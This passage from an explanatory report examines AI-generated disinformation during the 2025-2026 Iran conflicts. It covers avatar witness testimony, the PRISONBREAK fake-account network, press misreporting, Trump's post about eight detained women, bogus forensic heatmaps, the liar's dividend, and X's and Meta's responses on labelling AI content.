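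Maral's allegation of group rape resembles abuses that investigators have documented. The similarity makes the allegation more believable but doesn't confirm it, because the protests and some of the forces involved were different in January 2026. Gathering evidence of that crackdown was also exceptionally dangerous. Alimardani writes that guards at checkpoints searched phones and arrested people who had protest material on them. Rape survivors also face stigma, so a lack of public witnesses would be little indication of how common such assaults were.

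The critics' suspicion of an Israeli company gives no reason to doubt the earlier findings. Amnesty's researchers interviewed survivors directly, over secure connections, and published their accounts under pseudonyms. Readers cannot identify most of these survivors, just as they cannot identify Maral, but they can read how Amnesty, which has long experience of such work, gathered and assessed the accounts.

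### Other ways to hide a witness

Journalists usually protect witnesses by blurring the face, filming a silhouette or altering the voice. These methods make it obvious that something is missing. An avatar hides the face at least as well but replaces it with an invented one. Viewers who miss the disclosure may think they have seen the witness.

The International Criminal Court can distort a witness's face and voice for the public, but the judges still see the real person and the defence can question her. Maral's viewers have no equivalent of those judges.

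The closest older method to an avatar is an actor reading a transcript, since an actor also supplies expressions that the witness never made. Audiences are used to this and can generally tell when they are watching an actor, especially if a caption says so. They are much less used to a synthetic face that looks like someone giving an interview.

David France's documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) used AI to disguise witnesses while preserving more of the real person. To protect people fleeing the persecution of gay men in Chechnya, the film-makers laid volunteers' faces over theirs but kept the speakers' expressions. The film tells viewers about the disguise at the start. One of the men, Maxim Lapunov, later went public, and his digital face dissolves on screen to reveal his own, which shows viewers that at least one of the disguised witnesses was real.

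AI content can cause problems even when it is labelled. In 2023 Amnesty's Norwegian branch posted labelled AI images of police violence in Colombia, saying it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals. It withdrew them after critics, including photojournalists, said that fake pictures would damage trust in real evidence. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* describes an extreme case: Amina, a fictional refugee from Sudan in the form of a chatbot with a face. A class at United Nations University built her to teach people about the conflict. Amina makes up answers to users' questions, whereas an avatar speaking for Maral should repeat only what Maral said.

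Viewers who could see a witness's face still could not be sure that the witness was telling the truth. Iranian state television shows real detainees under their own names, and some recite confessions that interrogators forced on them. Alimardani gives the example of Venus Hossein-Nejad, a 28-year-old woman from the Baha'i religious minority.

If the organisers did use Maral's real voice, they could have played it over a black screen or a silhouette. That would have hidden her face just as well, and critics could not have called her a deepfake, but it would have lost some of the emotional effect the consultancy wants. Mlamdovsky Somech has told Ynet, as quoted by Quds News Network, that the technology can "create empathy" and produce a viral response. That might be worth the extra suspicion in a campaign video, but a plain recording would be better for testimony that somebody may one day want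 to use against the men responsible.

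## How the press, governments and X reacted

The Citizen Lab findings got modest coverage in October 2025. When they returned to the news in April 2026, people confused them with two other stories about Iranian women. By then, both supporters and opponents of Iran's government were dismissing real evidence as AI-generated.

### The first coverage

CyberScoop, a computer security news site, opened its report by calling the PRISONBREAK network "Israeli-backed" and left out Citizen Lab's statement that it could not attribute the network conclusively. The Israeli news site Ynet was more careful, calling the campaign "alleged" in its headline and telling readers that Citizen Lab had stopped short of a definite attribution. But Ynet also wrote that the fake Evin video appeared "moments after" the air strike began, when it actually appeared 48 minutes later.

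Iranian state media also used CyberScoop's article. Iran Daily, an English-language newspaper that belongs to the state news agency, reprinted most of it, with credit, on 6 October as *Exposing Israeli Ploys to Create Unrest in Iran* (2025). The editors changed "Israeli government" to "Israeli cabinet" and called Israel "the entity", presumably because Iran does not recognise it as a state. The first change seems to have been mechanical, since the government clients of two Israeli firms also became "cabinet clients".

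Two of Iran Daily's cuts to CyberScoop's article changed its meaning. The newspaper removed a statement that groups such as Human Rights Watch track mistreatment, torture and executions at Evin, though it kept the statement that the prison holds thousands of political prisoners. CyberScoop also explained that the network's most-viewed Evin video combined AI imagery with real footage of repression. Iran Daily mentioned only the AI imagery, so its readers could easily think the whole video was invented. It also repeated CyberScoop's wrong dates for the war and the strike.

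Little of the coverage added new evidence, apart from the Israeli newspapers' investigation of the campaign for Pahlavi. The AI Incident Database entry on PRISONBREAK still lists only one source, the Citizen Lab report.

### What X did about the accounts

By 3 October, X had not replied to Citizen Lab's notice about the accounts. That day, Fittarelli (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that several of them were still active. He did not say whether X had suspended the others or their operators had stopped posting.

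Nobody seems to have reported since then whether X removed the accounts. Citizen Lab has not updated its report with an answer, and the PDF it uploaded in August 2026 was still version 1.0. Fittarelli and colleagues point out that X's authenticity policies cover the artificial use of likes and reposts to affect traffic, so X would have had grounds to act.

The company acted faster in another case. In March 2026 it suspended 31 accounts that were posting fake videos of the new war, according to Free Press Journal's *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts*. Someone had hacked the accounts and, on 27 February, renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. X traced them to an operator in Pakistan. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, also said that one widely shared clip of an attack on Tel Aviv had been made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

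Those accounts were easier to deal with because hacking is a clear violation and the matching names identified the group. But the case shows that X can sometimes identify who is behind a network, which Citizen Lab could not do from outside the company.

### How separate stories merged in April 2026

The X post of 21 April about Generative AI for Good brought PRISONBREAK back into the news. IBTimes UK put the post's accusation in its headline, but its article mentions the consultancy only in the embedded post.

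A second embedded post, by the American broadcaster Owen Shroyer, adds to the confusion. It asks why "they all" have the same headshot from the same photo shoot. Shroyer was apparently referring to pictures of eight Iranian women that President Trump had shared that day, but IBTimes UK never mentions them. Readers could easily conclude that a single Israeli operation was behind the fake accounts, the avatar testimonies and the photographs of the eight women.

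IBTimes UK also made two mistakes about the Evin videos:

- It says that the network's 11:52 post contained the deepfake and that a second account shared it at 12:05. The 11:52 post only announced an explosion, and the 12:05 post was the network's first with the clip.
- It says that the deepfake got more than 46,000 views and 3,500 likes. Those figures belong to @KarNiloufar's edited video.

The first mistake makes the case for foreknowledge look stronger than it is. If the clip had gone up at 11:52, its maker would have had at most 35 minutes after the first bomb to make it, instead of 48, and the network would have had a finished video ready for its first mention of the attack. CyberScoop had reported both points correctly six months earlier.

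IBTimes UK also contradicts itself about who was responsible. It begins with Citizen Lab's judgement that an Israeli government body or contractor was "most likely" behind the network. But it ends by calling PRISONBREAK one of the first "confirmed" cases of a state-level actor using such fakes on civilians in wartime, though nobody had confirmed this.

Other outlets, including Quds News Network, made similar connections. On 24 April, Al Jazeera ran a story about fake female victims, which an aggregator listed as OnPage News' *How fake AI victims are being used to provide rationale for attacking Iran* (2026). Citizen Lab's findings do not cover the consultancy's witnesses or the women in Trump's post, so they give no reason to doubt that either group exists.

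### Trump and the eight women

The pictures came from Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel American activist, who claimed on 20 April that Iran was preparing to hang eight women. Trump shared a screenshot on Truth Social the next morning and asked Iran's leaders to release the women, which he said would be a good start to negotiations. The White House repeated the message on X. According to Alimardani, the State Department also translated it for its Persian-language Instagram account, and nobody in this chain appears to have checked the claim first.

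On 22 April Trump announced that Iran had cancelled executions planned for that night. He said it would release four of the women immediately and imprison the other four for a month. Alimardani found no court filing, journalist or human rights organisation that supported those numbers.

The women are real, but most were not facing execution. Oslo-based Iran Human Rights described their cases to the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Paternoster (2026), in *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters facing execution?*, also consulted the US-based group Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA).

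| Woman | What the groups and Alimardani reported in late April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Under sentence of death, but able to appeal |
| Mahboubeh Shabani | In prison in Mashhad on a capital charge, according to Iran Human Rights; HRA could not confirm how serious the charges were |
| Diana Taherabadi | In juvenile detention; officials threatened her with a death sentence, but there is no evidence that a court passed one |
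| Ensieh Nejati | In detention, according to HRA, with no confirmed death sentence |
| Ghazal Ghalandari | No news since her arrest in January |
| Venus Hossein-Nejad | Out on bail |
| Golnaz Naraghi | Out on bail |
| Panah Movahedi | Missing since the protests of 9 January |

(Alimardani writes at one point that only six of the women can be verified as real, but goes on to describe documented cases for all eight.)

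These cases are serious without exaggeration. Taherabadi was 15 when security forces took her from her home in her pyjamas. Shabani was accused of using her motorcycle to carry wounded protesters. Hemmati was convicted of acting on behalf of the "hostile government of the United States", so a public appeal from the American president may not have helped her.

Iran's judiciary also got the facts wrong. Its news agency, Mizan, called Trump's post fabricated and said none of the women had been sentenced to death, although both rights groups reported that Hemmati had.

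A rumour spread that the women did not exist. One X user joked on 22 April that Trump was begging Iran not to execute "8 AI-generated women". Latin Times' *Trump Says 8 Iranian Women Were Saved* (2026) attributes the claim that the pictures were AI-generated to the judiciary. Paternoster attributes it only to Iran-linked accounts, and the judiciary statement that Alimardani quotes does not include it. If the judiciary made the claim, it contradicted its own statement that it had already released some of the women.

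Iran's diplomats contradicted each other. The Mary Sue reported that an account in the name of the embassy in South Africa cheered that Trump had "saved 8 AI-generated people", while the Sierra Leone embassy's account said that four of the eight had been free for weeks. The South Africa account then posted AI-generated pictures of eight women in hijab, labelled as such, with a caption that called them the next girls due for execution and thanked ChatGPT.

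Alimardani thinks the pictures in Trump's post were real photographs retouched with AI. She points to their matching black backgrounds, beauty filters and unnaturally smooth skin, but reports no forensic test. Such retouching would explain why Shroyer thought they came from one photo shoot.

### How fakes help people deny real abuses

Alimardani argues that careless or invented material makes it harder to defend real victims. Iran's authorities make it dangerous to record abuses, so few authentic pictures get out. Activists, foreign governments and opposition media fill the gap with retouched, unverified or fabricated pictures. Once somebody exposes a fake, the authorities can use it to discredit genuine evidence. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from the existence of fakes.

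Her best example involves an AI-generated video that Iran International shared earlier in 2026. It supposedly showed political prisoners being taken to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary issued a formal statement exposing the fake, then used the fake to dismiss reports of prisoners' mistreatment more broadly as enemy propaganda. Iran International quietly removed the video.

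In Trump's case, the retouching probably mattered less than the false claim about the executions. Most of the women had not been sentenced to death, so the judiciary could have called the post fake news even if the photographs had not been retouched. But the retouched photographs looked AI-generated, which made it easier for strangers to believe that the women had never existed.

AI material about Iran was already common by then. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found seven AI-generated videos of the January protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made such videos.

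### Minab

The Minab school strike is a useful test of Alimardani's argument because it was the Iranian government's opponents who wrongly called a photograph of the children's graves fake. The photograph came from Iran's foreign minister, and Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed it was real.

Fakes about the same deaths were also circulating. Full Fact examined a widely shared picture of the burial that did not match the images from Iranian state media, and the forensics expert Siwei Lyu found that it was AI-generated. The earliest account that Full Fact could find had said so, but the picture then spread without that explanation. *AI on the frontlines*, EBU Spotlight's round-up of work by European broadcasters, includes a fact-check of a picture posted by Iran's embassy in Austria. It showed a bloodstained schoolbag, apparently in reference to Minab, and Google's SynthID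 detector identified it as made with Google's AI. The embassy's post gave doubters a reason to distrust genuine pictures from the Iranian government.

But people had reasons other than AI fakes to doubt the real evidence. DW found that Grok, X's AI chatbot, had wrongly linked genuine footage from Minab to a 2014 attack on a school in Pakistan. The opposition accounts also already distrusted the foreign minister. The Minab case therefore supports the claim that any side can call real evidence fake, but it does not show that AI fakes caused the disbelief.

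### Forensic tests that prove nothing

Some people went further and used technical-looking evidence to argue that real photographs were fake. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari, who worked for a news outlet close to the Iranian state, photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. The Guardian and The Telegraph published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmaps" of them and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were very likely AI-generated.

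In image forensics, a heatmap uses colour to show where a program has found something irregular. Two specialists consulted for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) rejected these heatmaps. Nikos Sarris explained that AI detectors usually judge a picture as a whole, while maps of particular areas are suited to detecting older kinds of editing. He also noted that the coloured areas did not correspond to anything meaningful in the photographs. İlke Demir pointed to a legend that read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense, and thought the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated.

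The best evidence that the photographs were authentic came from another photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had captured the same scene seconds later from a different position. Kouchari also posted his originals beside the published versions, which he had edited heavily. He wrote that he did not expect the originals to convince his accusers, and he later deleted the post. Retouching may have made the people in his photographs look artificial, as with the pictures of the eight women.

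A week later, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which looks for parts of an image that react differently when the image is compressed again. The journalist Craig Silverman found that the institute had not tested the original file but a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture. Screenshots add their own compression traces, so the result was worthless. The thread still got more than 600,000 views.

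Alimardani co-wrote most of the research behind these examples, and she and her colleagues at WITNESS look for this problem. Nobody has measured how often people reject authentic footage from Iran, or whether they do so more than they would without AI. But Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, also observed that people had passed off fakes as real and dismissed real material as fake during both the Iranian protests and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president.

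### New rules at X and Meta

X announced its first rule on disclosing AI content on 3 March 2026, days after the new war began. Users who post unlabeled AI-generated videos of an armed conflict lose their share of X's advertising money for 90 days, and repeat offenders lose it permanently. X finds violations through Community Notes or data that AI tools leave in a file. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that penalized accounts can still post such videos.

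Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls the rule notably narrow because it covers only people whom X pays. The rule would probably not have affected PRISONBREAK. No evidence suggests that the 53 accounts earned money from X, and whoever funded the operation wanted an uprising rather than advertising revenue. Even if X had paid the accounts, the rule would not have covered the fake song, the bank queues or the recycled balcony videos. It also would not have stopped Foreign Minister Sa'ar from sharing the Evin clip. Alimardani notes that X has published no figures on how often it enforces the rule.

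*AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, examines a fake video from the June 2025 war. The video showed wrecked buildings, supposedly in Haifa, with unrealistic white birds flying past. A Facebook page run from the Philippines and posing as a news source posted it to 161,000 followers, and it got more than 700,000 views.

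Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. An automated system sent it to outside fact-checkers, who didn't review it either, although Agence France-Presse had already debunked a very similar clip. Meta could automatically label AI-generated still images, but relied on users to declare AI video. The Board ruled that Meta should have attached a "High Risk AI" label. Its decision mentions PRISONBREAK and Sa'ar's Evin post in consecutive sentences, without noting that the network had posted the same clip.

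The Board thought Meta could have prevented the harm by enforcing its rules against deceptive accounts. Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked about it, then disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity. Enforcing such rules would have been more useful against PRISONBREAK than AI labels, since many of the operation's posts used ordinary editing, stolen videos or invented headlines. The Board has no authority over X, but @TelAviv_Tehran and the campaign for Pahlavi also used Instagram.

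Meta must answer the Board's recommendations but does not have to follow them. It replied to all seven on 8 May, as the Board's co-chair explains in Mansour (2026), in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*:

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Look for dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for outside partners to report it | Says it already does this |
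| Show users where content came from, using an industry standard | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI video, sound and images | Partly implemented |
| Add origin data and invisible watermarks to everything Meta's own AI tools make | Partly implemented |
| Apply "High Risk" labels far more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Publish the penalties for not declaring AI content | Assessing whether it is feasible |

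Mansour calls the refusal to write separate rules a missed opportunity. He also doubts that Meta's existing crisis process is enough, because it relies partly on harmful claims that experts have reviewed in advance, and war produces claims nobody predicted. Since 2021, Meta has at least partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations, but a few have remained under assessment for more than two years.
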